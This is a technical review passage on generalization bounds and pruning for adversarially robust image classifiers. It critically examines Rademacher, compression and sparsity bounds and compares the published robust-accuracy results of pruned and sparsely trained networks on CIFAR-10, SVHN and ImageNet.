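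The output of a single ReLU unit never falls when w·x rises, so the attacker shifts each coordinate exactly as for a linear classifier. Awasthi and colleagues proved that with ‖w‖₁ ≤ W the attack adds at most εW/(2√n) to the complexity of such a unit, the same as in the linear case. This argument can fail for several units, because a perturbation that lowers one unit's output can raise another's.

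### A lower bound that contains √d

The spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch the Euclidean length of a vector. Yin and colleagues considered all ReLU networks in which the spectral norms of the layers multiply to at most r. They proved that under a sup-norm attack the complexity of this class is at least

c·r·( ‖X‖_F/n + ε√(d/n) ),

where c is a constant and ‖X‖_F is the square root of the sum of all squared entries in the training inputs. For comparison, they quote an upper bound without an attack, by Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, that depends on d only logarithmically. That bound also limits the row lengths of each weight matrix.

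The √d appears because the class contains linear classifiers. Two hidden units with weights w and −w and output weights 1 and −1 compute

ReLU(w·x) − ReLU(−w·x) = w·x.

The two layers have spectral norms √2·‖w‖₂ and √2, so the class contains every linear classifier with ‖w‖₂ ≤ r/2. This also holds for deeper networks, because the extra layers can pass the two units' outputs on unchanged. A class fits random signs at least as well as any of its subsets does, so the lower bound for linear classifiers with a Euclidean constraint also applies to the whole class. These small networks also satisfy row-length limits like those of Bartlett and colleagues, unless the limits are extremely tight.

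The lower bound therefore doesn't rule out avoiding the √d with an L1 constraint on the first layer, which would exclude the evenly spread weight vectors that produce it.

### An L1-bounded first layer and a surrogate loss

Yin and colleagues avoided having to find the worst attack by replacing the worst-case loss with a surrogate, a larger loss that is easier to compute. An attack of size ε can change a network's output by at most ε times the largest L1 norm of its input gradient anywhere. In a network with one hidden layer, the gradient depends only on which units are active. Finding the pattern of active units that maximizes this norm is still hard, but Raghunathan and colleagues had proposed a semidefinite relaxation, which replaces the patterns with a larger set of matrices over which the maximum can be computed in polynomial time. Because the set is larger, the result can overestimate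 the attacker's gain but never underestimate it.

The surrogate margin is the ordinary margin minus ε times a number that depends only on the weights. Every example therefore loses the same amount, as in the linear case, and a similar argument works. Let b₁ bound the sum of the absolute values of all first-layer weights, and let b₂ bound the sum of the lengths of the output layer's rows. The attack then adds 2εb₁b₂/(γ√n) to the guarantee, where γ is the margin of the ramp loss. This term contains no power of d.

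One term in the bound on the true robust error is the fraction of training examples whose surrogate margin is at most γ. If the relaxation greatly overestimates the attacker's gain, this fraction can be close to 100% even when the network resists every real attack on its training set. The theorem therefore bounds the generalization gap of the surrogate loss, not of the true robust loss. The limit b₁ also adds up over hidden units, so it is 500 for a network with 500 units whose weight vectors each have an L1 norm of 1.

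The rest of the guarantee is much larger than the attack term. It includes

(60·log(n)·log(2d)/(γn)) · s₁s₂·( (b₁/s₁)^(2/3) + (b₂/s₂)^(2/3) )^(3/2) · ‖X‖_F,

where s₁ and s₂ limit the spectral norms of the two layers and d is at least the number of hidden units and classes. For the 60,000 training images of MNIST, which have a Euclidean length of about 9, this is about 505/γ even if all four limits are 1. The attack term at ε = 0.1 is about 0.0008/γ. With these limits no margin can exceed about 13, so the guarantee allows a gap of about 40. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the guarantee is vacuous, meaning that it would hold for any classifier.

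### A direct bound on the true worst-case scores

Awasthi and colleagues criticized the use of surrogates because a bound on the surrogate may not give a meaningful bound for the original network. They bounded the complexity of the true worst-case scores instead. Their network has one hidden layer with h units. Each unit's weights satisfy ‖w‖ₚ ≤ W, and the absolute values of the output weights sum to at most Λ. For ReLU units, a sup-norm attack and p = 1, the complexity is at most

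WΛ(B + ε)/√n · ( 1 + √(d(h + 1)·log 36) ),

where B is the largest absolute entry of any training input. With p = 2, there is another factor of √d in front. Choosing the L1 norm removes that factor but not the √d inside the bracket.

Since d(h + 1) is close to the number of weights in the network, the bound behaves like a parameter count. For d = 784, h = 100, W = Λ = 1, B = 1 and ε = 0.1, bringing the bound down to 0.1 takes about 34 million examples, before dividing by the margin. There is no matching lower bound, so the remaining √d may be an artifact of the proof. Awasthi and colleagues conclude only that choosing the right norm isn't enough to remove the √d from this bound.

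Awasthi and colleagues also proposed a data-dependent alternative. At its worst perturbation, each training example gives every hidden unit a positive, zero or negative input. They group the examples that produce the same signs across the hidden units, and replace the bracket in the formula with C·√Π, where Π is the largest number of groups that any network in the class produces and C is the number of different groupings that the class can produce.

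Neither Π nor C has a simple general bound. Under additional assumptions, Awasthi and colleagues bound Π by h raised to a power of order 1/ε². For ε = 0.1 that power is of order 100, although ε here refers to attacks in a different norm. They give no comparable bound for C. If C grew only as fast as √n, it would cancel the 1/√n factor and the guarantee would stop improving with more data. If a class could split n examples into two groups in every possible way, C would be at least 2^(n−1).

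The theorem also covers only attacks bounded in an Lr norm with r strictly between 1 and infinity, so it doesn't apply to sup-norm attacks.

### Compressing the network

Another approach is to show that a trained network is close to one of a limited number of simpler networks. Balda, Behboodi and colleagues (2019) did this with effective sparsity in *Adversarial Risk Bounds for Neural Networks through Sparsity based Compression*. They assumed only that no input entry exceeds 1 in absolute value, whereas most earlier bounds limited the Euclidean length of the inputs.

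Suppose that every network f has a replacement g from a finite set of N networks, and that their robust margins differ by at most γ on every training example. If f has a robust margin above γ on an example, then g classifies it correctly under every allowed attack. For a single fixed g, the robust error on n examples is close to its true value with high probability. Making this hold for all N candidates at once costs a term of order √(log N/n). With high probability,

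robust error of g ≤ share of training examples where f has a robust margin of at most γ + O(√(log N/n)).

The remaining task is to find a small set of replacements.

For a linear classifier with ‖w‖₁ = 1, Balda and colleagues keep the k largest weights, set the others to zero and round the remaining ones to a grid. They define effective sparsity differently from the ratio s(w) used so far. A vector is effectively s̄-sparse if

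(Σᵢ √|wᵢ|)² ≤ s̄·‖w‖₁.

Small weights increase this measure much more than they increase s(w). For one weight of 1 and 783 weights of 0.001, it is about 372, compared with 3.2 for s(w).

Dropping all but the k largest weights changes the L1 norm by at most s̄/(4k). Because the inputs have entries of at most 1 and the attack adds at most ε, the robust margin changes by at most (1 + ε)s̄/(4k). Balda and colleagues choose k = (1 + ε)s̄/(2γ), so dropping the small weights uses up half of the allowed change γ and rounding uses the other half. With s̄ = 10, ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.1, this keeps 55 weights. The resulting gap is of order

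√( (1 + ε)s̄/(γn) ),

up to logarithms, including a log d for choosing which weights to keep.

The attack multiplies the number of examples in this bound by only 1 + ε. Effective sparsity mostly reduces the part of the bound that is there even without an attack, as the L1 constraint did for linear classifiers. An L1 constraint alone needs on the order of log(d)/γ² examples and compression needs about s̄/γ, so compression improves on the L1 constraint only when s̄ is below roughly 1/γ, ignoring logarithms.

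Balda and colleagues use the largest L1 norm of any unit's incoming weights to measure how much a layer can amplify a sup-norm change. In a ReLU network, multiplying a layer by a positive constant doesn't change the predicted class, so they rescale every layer to make this norm 1. An attack of size ε can then change each output by at most ε.

Each layer has two kinds of effective sparsity. Every unit's incoming weights are effectively s̄₁-sparse, and the units' L1 norms add up to at most s̄₂ times the largest one. For an allowed error t in the layer, the compression keeps the 3s̄₂/t units with the largest L1 norms, keeps the 3s̄₁/(4t) largest weights of each, and rounds the weights it kept. Each step adds at most t/3 to the error. The logarithm of the number of possible compressed layers is of order s̄₁s̄₂/t².

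The errors add up through the layers. Balda and colleagues compare the original network under one perturbation with the compressed network under another, so the two inputs can differ by 2ε. Each layer passes on the error it receives and adds its own compression error. At the output, the error must stay below γ/2, because the margin is a difference between two outputs. Layers with more effective weights get a larger share of the remaining allowance, γ/2 − 2ε. For L layers, the gap is of order

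√(L/n) · (1 + γ/2 − ε)/(γ/2 − 2ε) · Σⱼ √(s̄₁s̄₂ of layer j),

again up to logarithms. Neither the input dimension nor the number of classes appears as a power.

The theorem requires ε < γ/4. After rescaling, no margin can exceed 1, so at ε = 0.2 most training images would need a robust margin above 0.8. The condition seems avoidable, because the lowest margins of two networks over all allowed perturbations differ by at most the largest difference between the networks under the same perturbation. This comparison removes the initial error of 2ε, and the middle factor becomes (1 + ε + γ/2)/(γ/2).

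The guarantee also applies to the compressed network, not the original trained network. Balda and colleagues left the extension to the original network to future work, but it follows from their error bounds, which hold for every input with entries of at most 1, not only the training examples. If the original network fails on a new input, the compressed one has a robust margin of at most γ there. Applying the counting argument to the compressed network at margin γ therefore gives a guarantee for the original, with 2γ in place of γ in the training term.

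Even with both changes, the bound is large. For three layers with s̄₁ = s̄₂ = 10, 60,000 examples, ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.5, the original formula gives 4.9 and the modified one about 1.15, ignoring constants and logarithms.

Balda and colleagues tested the theory on MNIST with a network of three fully connected layers of 500, 150 and 10 units. They trained on ordinary images for the first half of training, then added adversarial examples and gradually raised the attack size from 0.05 to 0.2. Once adversarial training began, the bound fell along with the measured robust error, and both kinds of effective sparsity tended to improve. They conclude that inducing sparsity makes networks more robust and improves generalization, but the experiment doesn't show this because they never imposed sparsity separately. Adversarial training could have lowered the robust error and concentrated the weights without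 one causing the other.

### Deep networks and the √d in a Euclidean attack size

*Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* later extended the analysis to deeper networks and the true robust loss. Its proof follows perturbed inputs through the layers and multiplies the layers' norms. The inputs contribute the sum of their largest norm and ε, multiplied by the dimension factor from the linear theorem, so using L1 norms again avoids the √d.

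Other bounds use PAC-Bayes theory, which first bounds the error of a network with randomly perturbed weights and then transfers the bound to the network itself. Jin, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *S2O*, compare two of them. The first, by Farnia, Zhang and Tse, covers specific attack algorithms, such as a single gradient step, and contains an extra factor that grows with the attack size and with products of spectral norms. The second, by Xiao and colleagues, covers the worst allowed attack and removes that factor. For L layers with h units each, its gap is of order

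(B + ε)·L·√( h·log(Lh)·Φ/n )/γ,

apart from a smaller term for the failure probability. Here B limits the Euclidean length of the inputs. Φ is the product of the squared spectral norms, multiplied by the sum over layers of ‖W‖_F²/‖W‖₂², where ‖W‖_F² is the sum of the squared weights and ‖W‖₂ is the spectral norm. Without an attack the bound is the same with B in place of B + ε. Jin and colleagues add the correlations between weights to such a bound and use them to design a training penalty.

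In these formulas ε is a Euclidean length, so the size of a sup-norm attack must be multiplied by √d, as in the linear case. For inputs with 3,072 colour values and a sup-norm attack of 8/255, ε is 1.74. If a typical entry has size 0.5, B is about 28, and the attack raises the bound by about 6%. For inputs rescaled to a Euclidean length of 1, the same attack raises B + ε from 1 to 2.74.

*Bridging the Gap* (2024) gives bounds for deep networks under attack that match the best bounds without an attack, including the one by Bartlett and colleagues. The lower bound of Yin and colleagues still applies to any such result for sup-norm attacks, so the bounds can match only if the √d enters through the size of the perturbed inputs.

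Bounds based on Φ also don't measure sparsity. The ratio ‖W‖_F²/‖W‖₂² is close to 1 if one direction dominates the matrix, however many of its entries are zero. A 784 × 784 matrix with every entry equal to 1 has a ratio of 1. In the identity matrix of the same size, only 0.13% of the entries are nonzero, but the ratio is 784.

*Adversarial robustness of sparse local Lipschitz predictors* (2022) uses a different kind of sparsity, in which most hidden units are inactive for a given input but the weights can be dense. Its bound depends on the parts of the weight matrices that connect active units, and the attack contributes a term that falls as 1/n instead of 1/√n.

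### Counting the nonzero weights

Nong and Ledent (2026), in *Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity*, proved a bound that depends directly on exact sparsity. For an L-layer network with s nonzero weights in total, the gap between the expected and the training ramp loss is of order

√(L·s/n) + L/√n,

apart from logarithms and a term for the failure probability. The inputs must have bounded Euclidean length, and there is no attacker. For each possible level of sparsity, the proof counts how many distinguishable networks it allows, then combines the levels. The size of the weights and the margin enter only through logarithms, and so does the number of positions where the nonzero weights could be.

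A second theorem covers weights that are small but not zero. For each layer, its bound depends on the number of large weights, which are few, and the size of the many small ones. The user can choose each layer's cutoff between large and small weights after training to get the smallest bound. On CIFAR-10, Nong and Ledent trained convolutional networks with a penalty that encourages sparse weights. With logarithmic terms left out, their bounds were much smaller than one based on the total number of weights.

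Nong and Ledent's bound can be much smaller than earlier ones. We follow them in setting all spectral norms to 1 and treat the depth as constant. For a layer with 1,000 inputs, 1,000 outputs and 10,000 nonzero weights, counting all parameters then gives a term proportional to √1,000,000 = 1,000. Their bound gives √10,000 = 100, and the spectral-norm bounds give √(10,000 × 1,000), or about 3,160. Another bound for sparse networks, by Galanti and colleagues, contains a factor kᴸ, where k is the largest number of connections into any unit and L is the number of layers. For k = 10 and L = 5, this factor is 100,000.

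The new bound is still too large for networks of practical size. The table applies it to an 18-layer network with 11 million weights, trained on the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10. The table includes only the term √(L·s/n), and the omitted constants and logarithms would probably make the values larger.

| Weights removed | Nonzero weights | Value for 50,000 images | Images needed for a value of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
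| None | 11,000,000 | 63 | 19.8 billion |
| 90% | 1,100,000 | 20 | 1.98 billion |
| 99% | 110,000 | 6.3 | 198 million |
| 99.9% | 11,000 | 2.0 | 19.8 million |
| 99.975% | about 2,800 | 1.0 | 5 million |

The value falls below 1 only with fewer than about 2,800 nonzero weights, and a gap of 1 guarantees nothing. For the value to reach 0.1 with 50,000 images, the network could have only about 28 nonzero weights. Nong and Ledent state that their bounds remain vacuous for large, deep networks, and that the same holds for all bounds that cover a whole class of networks without using the data to narrow it down.

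These values are upper limits, and the actual gap of a network with 110,000 weights may be a few percentage points. The drop from 63 to 6.3 therefore doesn't mean that pruning shrinks the actual gap. A bound can even move in the opposite direction from the actual gap. In tests of adversarially trained convolutional networks on MNIST, *Concave Certificates* (2026) found that greater depth and width did not make the gap grow sharply, and that the gap was larger with 196 input pixels than with 3,136.

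The bound implies that a number of examples proportional to L·s, up to logarithmic factors, is enough for a small generalization gap, however wide the network was before pruning.

The same rate should hold under attack, although Nong and Ledent don't prove this. If two networks give nearly equal scores on every input within the attacker's reach, their robust margins are nearly equal too. A sup-norm attack lengthens the inputs by at most ε√d, and input length affects the bound only through a logarithm. The attack would therefore add almost nothing to the bound, whether the network is sparse or dense. This means the bound cannot show that sparsity reduces the extra data needed for robustness, because it includes almost no extra data for either kind of network. Similarly, Cullina and colleagues showed that an attack leaves the VC dimension of linear classifiers unchanged.

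It also leaves open whether a network with only 2,800 weights can classify the training images correctly under attack.

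## Experiments with pruned and sparsely trained networks

The sparsest 18-layer networks in the experiments below keep 1% of their weights, which is about 40 times too many for Nong and Ledent's bound to guarantee anything. The best of them has a robust accuracy (the share of test images classified correctly under attack) of 45.5% on CIFAR-10 against a strong sup-norm attack of size 8/255, compared with 49.5% for the dense network it came from.

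Whether removing weights can raise robust accuracy is harder to settle, because it depends on when the weights are removed, how long training lasts and how strong the test attack is. The experiments date from 2018 to 2024, so their results reflect the training methods of those years.

Magnitude pruning, the simplest pruning method, removes the weights with the smallest absolute values. Unstructured pruning removes single weights, while structured pruning removes whole filters or units. A mask records which weights remain. Most methods then fine-tune the network by training the remaining weights further. At 90% sparsity, 90% of the weights are zero.

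Researchers estimate robust accuracy by running an attack, which may miss perturbations that would have worked, so the measured accuracy is an upper limit on the true robust accuracy. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step, moving every input coordinate by ε in the direction that raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and returns to the allowed range after each. AutoAttack combines four attacks that need no manual tuning, and it usually finds more errors than PGD alone. Unless stated otherwise, the attack size ε is 8/255.

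### Networks trained without attacks

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness*, studied sparse versions of classifiers trained on ordinary images. They concluded that moderately increasing sparsity makes nonlinear networks more robust to both sup-norm and Euclidean attacks, but too much sparsity makes them less robust. In their theory, sup-norm robustness means accuracy after one FGSM step.

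For a linear classifier, one step is already the best possible attack. Guo and colleagues proved that

accuracy under attack ≤ t·m/(ε‖w‖₁),

where t is the ordinary accuracy and m is the average score in favour of the correct class among correctly classified examples. They infer that a sparse w gives relatively robust predictions. A smaller L1 norm does raise this ceiling, but a high ceiling doesn't guarantee high accuracy. If t·m is larger than ε‖w‖₁, the ceiling is above 100% and excludes nothing.

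Their theorem for ReLU networks concerns the local Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the difference between two class scores can change near an input. No perturbation smaller than the score difference divided by this constant can change the prediction. The theorem multiplies each weight matrix by a random mask and bounds the average constant by c·(1 − η), where η grows with the share of masked weights. In the proof, η is a lower bound on the probability that every unit in the last hidden layer is inactive. For one hidden layer with 100 units, 100 nonzero inputs and 90% masking, η is 0.9^10,000, or about 10^(−457), which is the chance that the mask removes all 10,000 weights. The theorem also doesn't cover the score difference, which pruning can reduce too. It therefore gives little reason to expect a pruned network to be more robust.

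A single gradient step is also a weak test of a network's robustness, because the gradient changes as the input moves. Suppose the score in favour of the correct class is |x − 0.03| − 0.02, which two ReLU units and a constant can compute. At x = 0 the score is 0.01, and it falls as x rises. With ε = 0.1, FGSM jumps to x = 0.1, where the score is 0.05 and the prediction is still correct. A PGD step of 0.03 lands at x = 0.03, where the score is −0.02 and the prediction is wrong. Pruning can change the curvature around an input so that FGSM misses more often, without removing the errors that a stronger attack would find.

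Sehwag, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *HYDRA*, trained an undefended VGG-16, a 16-layer network with 15.3 million weights, on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. It classified 95.0% of clean test images correctly and 0% under PGD. A network could therefore improve by several points against a single-step attack and still have no robustness. Piras, Pintor and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Pruning*, a survey and benchmark, call the evaluation in one study potentially unreliable because its only attack was FGSM, which takes a single step. In that study, removing filters appeared to improve robustness without adversarial training.

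A network trained without any defense can still contain a partly robust subnetwork. Sehwag and colleagues kept the weights of their undefended VGG-16 fixed and searched for the half to remove that gave the lowest loss on adversarial examples. The remaining half had a robust accuracy of 43.5% under PGD without any fine-tuning, compared with 51.9% for a network they trained adversarially from the start. Choosing which of 15.3 million weights to keep is itself a form of training, and the robustness comes from using adversarial examples in that choice. Pruning that ignores the attack lacks this source of robustness.

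### The capacity argument

Adversarial training has to classify a whole box around each training example correctly, which can require a more complicated boundary than classifying the examples alone. For example, the horizontal line at height 0.15 separates positive examples at (0, 0.3) and (2, 0.3) from a negative example at (1, 0). If the attacker can move each coordinate by up to 0.2, no line works. The attacker can lower both positive examples to height 0.1, and any line that keeps both on its positive side also keeps their midpoint, (1, 0.1), on that side. But the attacker can also move the negative example to that midpoint.

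The three boxes do not overlap, so a nonlinear classifier can still separate them. The score |x₁ − 1| − 0.5 gives each example a robust margin of 0.3 but requires two ReLU units, so classifying the same data robustly takes a larger network.

According to the capacity argument, a robust classifier needs more parameters than an ordinary one, so removing parameters should hurt it more. Madry and colleagues found that wider networks are much more robust. Sehwag and colleagues cited that work and tested the converse by training VGG4, a small network with 460,000 weights before pruning, from scratch at several sparsity levels. At 75% sparsity, ordinary accuracy after ordinary training fell to 92% of the dense network's. Robust accuracy after adversarial training fell further, to 79% of the dense network's at ε = 2/255 and 74% under the stronger attack at ε = 8/255.

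Larger networks lost less accuracy, although their robust accuracy still fell faster than their ordinary accuracy. Removing 90% of the weights from a wide residual network (WideResNet-28-10) lowered its robust accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points. The number of remaining weights seems to matter more than the fraction removed, as the capacity argument predicts.

The argument also implies that sparsity can reduce sample complexity only up to a point. If a sparse network cannot separate the boxes around its training examples, its robust error has a floor that more data cannot lower. More capacity removes this floor but makes it easier to fit noise, so the best level of sparsity should depend on the amount of data as well as the network.

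### Pruning after adversarial training

HYDRA starts from an adversarially trained network and gives each weight an importance score, at first proportional to the weight itself. It then searches for the weights to keep. During this search, the network makes its predictions with only the highest-scoring weights, but training on adversarial examples updates all the scores, so a removed weight can return. After the search, HYDRA permanently removes the lowest-scoring weights and fine-tunes the rest. Sehwag and colleagues trained on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and 500,000 additional images that another model had labelled. They tested with 50 PGD steps and ten restarts. The table gives robust accuracy in percent for VGG-16.

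| Method | Dense | 90% sparse | 95% sparse | 99% sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HYDRA | 51.9 | 49.5 | 48.7 | 41.7 |
| Magnitude pruning | 51.9 | 47.7 | 45.2 | 34.1 |
| Sparse network trained from scratch | – | 45.6 | 42.3 | 24.6 |

All three sparse networks in a column have the same number of nonzero weights, yet at 99% sparsity their robust accuracies range from 24.6% to 41.7%. A bound that depends only on the number of nonzero weights has the same complexity term for all three. Their accuracies differ because of which weights remain and what training came before, and HYDRA needs the dense network for both.

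Against AutoAttack, the dense VGG-16 had a robust accuracy of 48.3% and the 95% sparse one 44.8%, about the same loss from pruning as under PGD. On ImageNet, with a 50-layer network and ε = 4/255, pruning reduced robust accuracy much more, from 32.0% to 21.4% at 95% sparsity and to 13.0% at 99%. Pruning raised robust accuracy in one of the four adversarially trained pairs of network and dataset, a WideResNet-28-4 on SVHN (photographs of house numbers), where it rose from 60.1% to 62.8% at 90% sparsity, then fell to 59.8% at 95%.

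The improvements were more consistent for networks with provable robustness. Verified accuracy counts only the test images for which a program can prove that no allowed attack changes the prediction. Sehwag and colleagues used two training methods for provable robustness at ε = 2/255, each with a small and a larger convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Pruning 90% of the larger network's weights raised verified accuracy by 1.0 to 1.9 points in all four cases. On CIFAR-10 with one of the methods, verified accuracy was between 45.9% and 46.1% at every sparsity from 10% to 90%, against 45.5% for the dense network. The smaller network improved in only one of four cases.

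Part of this improvement may come from the proof method. For the networks whose verified accuracy barely changed with sparsity, the program computes a range for each unit that contains its value under any attack. In the first layer, the range extends ε‖w‖₁ to either side of the unit's value on the original image, where w is the unit's weight vector. In later layers, the ranges grow with the L1 norms of those layers' weights. Removing some weights while keeping the others the same narrows the ranges, so a program can verify more images even when the network resists no more real attacks.

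Wang, Liao and colleagues (2020) were more favourable to pruning, concluding in *Achieving Adversarial Robustness via Sparsity* that sparse weights improve robustness. They adversarially trained several networks with 10 PGD steps, pruned them, adversarially retrained them and tested them with 100 PGD steps. The table gives robust accuracy for global magnitude pruning, which ranks the weights of all layers together. Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

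| Network and data | Dense | 30% sparse | 60% sparse | 90% sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 49.4 | 46.6 | 49.6 | 47.1 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 44.7 | 44.2 | 43.5 | 44.4 |
| DenseNet-BC, CIFAR-10 | 44.3 | 43.4 | 42.9 | 36.9 |
| ResNet-18, Tiny-ImageNet | 14.4 | 15.8 | 16.1 | 17.3 |
| DenseNet-121, Tiny-ImageNet | 19.7 | 20.5 | 19.9 | 18.7 |

The CIFAR-10 rows show no general improvement. ResNet-18 is worse at 30% sparsity than at 60%, which suggests that the training run and the choice of checkpoint can cause differences of up to three points. Wang and colleagues report the checkpoint with the highest sum of ordinary and robust accuracy. The steady rise for ResNet-18 on Tiny-ImageNet is the best evidence in the table that pruning can help. However, every pruned network received a second round of adversarial training, so a fair test would give the dense network a second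 round too.

In a method they call inverse weights inheritance, Wang and colleagues trained a sparse network, copied its weights into the full-sized one, restored the removed weights to their initial values and trained everything again. For VGG-16, the original dense network had a robust accuracy of 44.7%, the 90% sparse one 45.2% and the new dense one 47.5%. The network with the highest robust accuracy was therefore not exactly sparse. Its weights were closer to zero than those of the original, which they count as a form of sparsity, but restarting the training may also have helped. Their attempt to make large networks sparse directly, by adding a penalty to the loss, failed.

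They support the link between small weights and robustness by showing that a product of weight norms bounds the local Lipschitz constant. As with linear classifiers, shrinking all the weights lowers this bound without making any prediction more robust. They also apply the bound to the number of nonzero weights by setting the norm's exponent to zero, but their theorem covers only the exponents that correspond to sup-norm and Euclidean attacks.

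### Sparsity during adversarial training and robust overfitting

Yin and colleagues also tested an L1 penalty on the weights of a four-layer ReLU network, with two convolutional and two fully connected layers, trained adversarially on MNIST. The robust generalization gap shrank as the penalty grew, as it had for their linear classifiers.

The difference between a smaller gap and a lower test error matters most for robust overfitting, the late rise in robust test error during adversarial training. In *Sparsity Winning Twice*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs. They held back a tenth of the training images for validation and reported test accuracy at the epoch with the best robust validation accuracy and at the last epoch. The dense network's robust accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack was 51.1% at its best epoch and 43.6% at the last.

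"Sparsity Winning Twice: Better Robust Generalization from More Efficient Training" (Chen et al., 2022) imposes sparsity in two ways. Robust Bird uses a static mask. It trains the network for a few epochs on ordinary images and, after each epoch, computes the mask that magnitude pruning would give. When the mask has almost stopped changing, it resets the remaining weights to their initial values and trains only those weights, this time on adversarial examples. Flying Bird uses a dynamic mask that starts out random. Every 2,000 training steps, it removes the smallest weights and adds the same number of connections where the loss gradient is largest.

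A variant, Flying Bird+, also adjusts the sparsity. It prunes more when the gap between training and validation accuracy has widened in most of the recent epochs, and it adds more connections when the validation loss stalls. Because the method is designed to limit this gap, a narrow gap is not independent evidence that it works.

The table compares networks with 10% of the weights of ResNet-18. "Small dense" is a narrower network with the same number of weights and no zeros. The last column adds the gap to the final test accuracy.

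| Network | Gap | Best epoch | Final epoch | Final training accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full dense | 38.8 | 51.1 | 43.6 | 82.4 |
| Small dense | 13.9 | 46.8 | 45.5 | 59.3 |
| Random mask | 15.1 | 47.1 | 45.0 | 60.1 |
| Robust Bird | 16.6 | 49.1 | 46.6 | 63.2 |
| Flying Bird | 20.1 | 51.0 | 48.1 | 68.2 |
| Flying Bird+ | 15.2 | 50.9 | 49.3 | 64.4 |

Flying Bird+ narrows the gap between final training and test accuracy by 23.7 points relative to the dense network. Its test accuracy is 5.7 points higher and its training accuracy is 18.0 points lower, so about three quarters of the reduction comes from fitting the training images less well. The small dense network has the narrowest gap in the table but also the lowest best-epoch accuracy, so the gap alone is a poor way to rank the networks.

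The sparse networks use a limited number of weights better than a small dense network does. With each network measured at its best epoch, Flying Bird is 4.2 points more accurate than the small dense network with the same number of weights. Chen and colleagues conclude that the pattern of connections matters as well as their number. However, Flying Bird is only about as accurate as the full dense network.

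Early stopping, which uses the network saved at the best validation epoch, is a much simpler remedy for robust overfitting than sparsity. It raises the dense network's robust accuracy from 43.6% to 51.1%, higher than the final robust accuracy of any sparse network that Chen and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18. Sparsity would have to improve robust accuracy beyond what early stopping achieves, and the best-epoch figures measure whether it does.

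The next table gives the change from the dense network to Flying Bird+ at 80% sparsity for six combinations of network and dataset. CIFAR-100 has as many images as CIFAR-10, divided into 100 classes.

| Network and data | Gap | Best epoch | Final epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 38.8 → 23.9 | 51.1 → 51.7 | 43.6 → 47.5 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 54.6 → 20.1 | 26.9 → 26.7 | 19.6 → 23.4 |
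| ResNet-18, Tiny-ImageNet | 36.8 → 13.2 | 20.8 → 20.4 | 15.8 → 19.1 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 28.0 → 17.8 | 48.3 → 48.3 | 42.7 → 45.2 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 63.2 → 34.6 | 22.8 → 22.9 | 18.1 → 19.0 |
| WideResNet-34-10, CIFAR-10 | 52.6 → 46.7 | 54.7 → 55.3 | 46.8 → 46.8 |

The gap shrinks by 6 to 34 points, while best-epoch accuracy rises or falls by at most 0.6 points. Because Chen and colleagues report one value per setting, these small accuracy changes may be noise. Final-epoch accuracy rises in five of the six cases, so sparse training reduces robust overfitting in most of them.

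In the WideResNet-34-10 row, the gap narrows by 5.9 points and the final test accuracy does not change, so the whole reduction comes from lower training accuracy. The gaps must refer to the final epoch, because adding the dense network's gap of 52.6 points to its best-epoch accuracy of 54.7% would give a training accuracy above 100%.

The pattern is similar under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10, the dense ResNet-18 had a best-epoch accuracy of 47.4%, compared with 47.6% for Flying Bird, 47.1% for Flying Bird+ and 45.9% for Robust Bird, all three at 80% sparsity. At the final epoch, the dense network had 41.6% and Flying Bird+ had 44.1%.

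Chen and colleagues attribute the narrower gap to flatter loss surfaces, on which small changes to the weights change the loss less. Their plots do show flatter surfaces around the sparse networks than around the dense one. But they did not vary flatness separately from sparsity, so the plots don't establish that flatness narrowed the gap. Lower capacity explains much of the effect more directly, since a network that can't reach 82% robust training accuracy has less room to overfit. The best-supported practical benefit is less computation. At 90% sparsity, Flying Bird+ used about 9% of the dense network's training operations and came within 0.3 points of the dense network's best-epoch accuracy.

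### Pruned networks under AutoAttack

Methods are hard to compare across publications because the attacks differ. Piras and colleagues surveyed 26 methods for pruning networks while preserving robustness, and only nine had results under AutoAttack. Some of the others predate AutoAttack. They then ran AutoAttack on networks pruned with the 11 methods they could get working code for, using ResNet-18 and VGG-16 on the full test sets of CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

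Rechecking a set of published robust accuracies for CIFAR-10 showed that they were 1.7 to 6.4 points too high, mostly because the original tests relied on PGD. For Flying Bird at 90% sparsity on ResNet-18, the published figure was 51.0% and AutoAttack gave 46.5%. AutoAttack lowers the accuracy of dense networks too, so these corrections alone don't show that sparse networks are worse. But comparing a sparse network tested with PGD to a dense one tested with AutoAttack would favour the sparse one by more than most of the claimed improvements.

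Five of the unstructured methods start from an adversarially trained dense network, which Piras and colleagues also tested. With two networks and three sparsity levels, this gives 30 direct comparisons on CIFAR-10. The pruned network has lower robust accuracy in 29 of them. The exception is HYDRA on VGG-16 at 90% sparsity, where robust accuracy was 42.8% before pruning and 43.8% after.

The results on SVHN are more mixed. The pruned network was more robust in six of the 23 comparisons where training succeeded, all six at 90% or 95% sparsity. The largest improvement, from 42.1% to 46.0%, came with HARP, a method that learns how many weights each layer should keep. But HARP's dense starting network was weaker than HYDRA's, which reached 44.7%, so some of the improvement may only make up for poor initial training. Piras and colleagues had to adapt several of the programs to SVHN and base their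 main conclusions on CIFAR-10.

The distribution of zeros across layers had a large effect on robust accuracy. At 99% sparsity on CIFAR-10, HARP and Flying Bird were the only methods with a robust accuracy above 40% on both networks, and both choose each layer's sparsity separately. The table shows the same effect for plain magnitude pruning on ResNet-18. LAMP is a formula that sets the sparsity of each layer and takes little compute.

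| Method | 90% sparse | 95% sparse | 99% sparse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude pruning | 39.7 | 37.6 | 30.0 |
| Magnitude pruning with LAMP | 42.2 | 39.9 | 37.0 |
| HYDRA | 43.3 | 42.5 | 38.8 |
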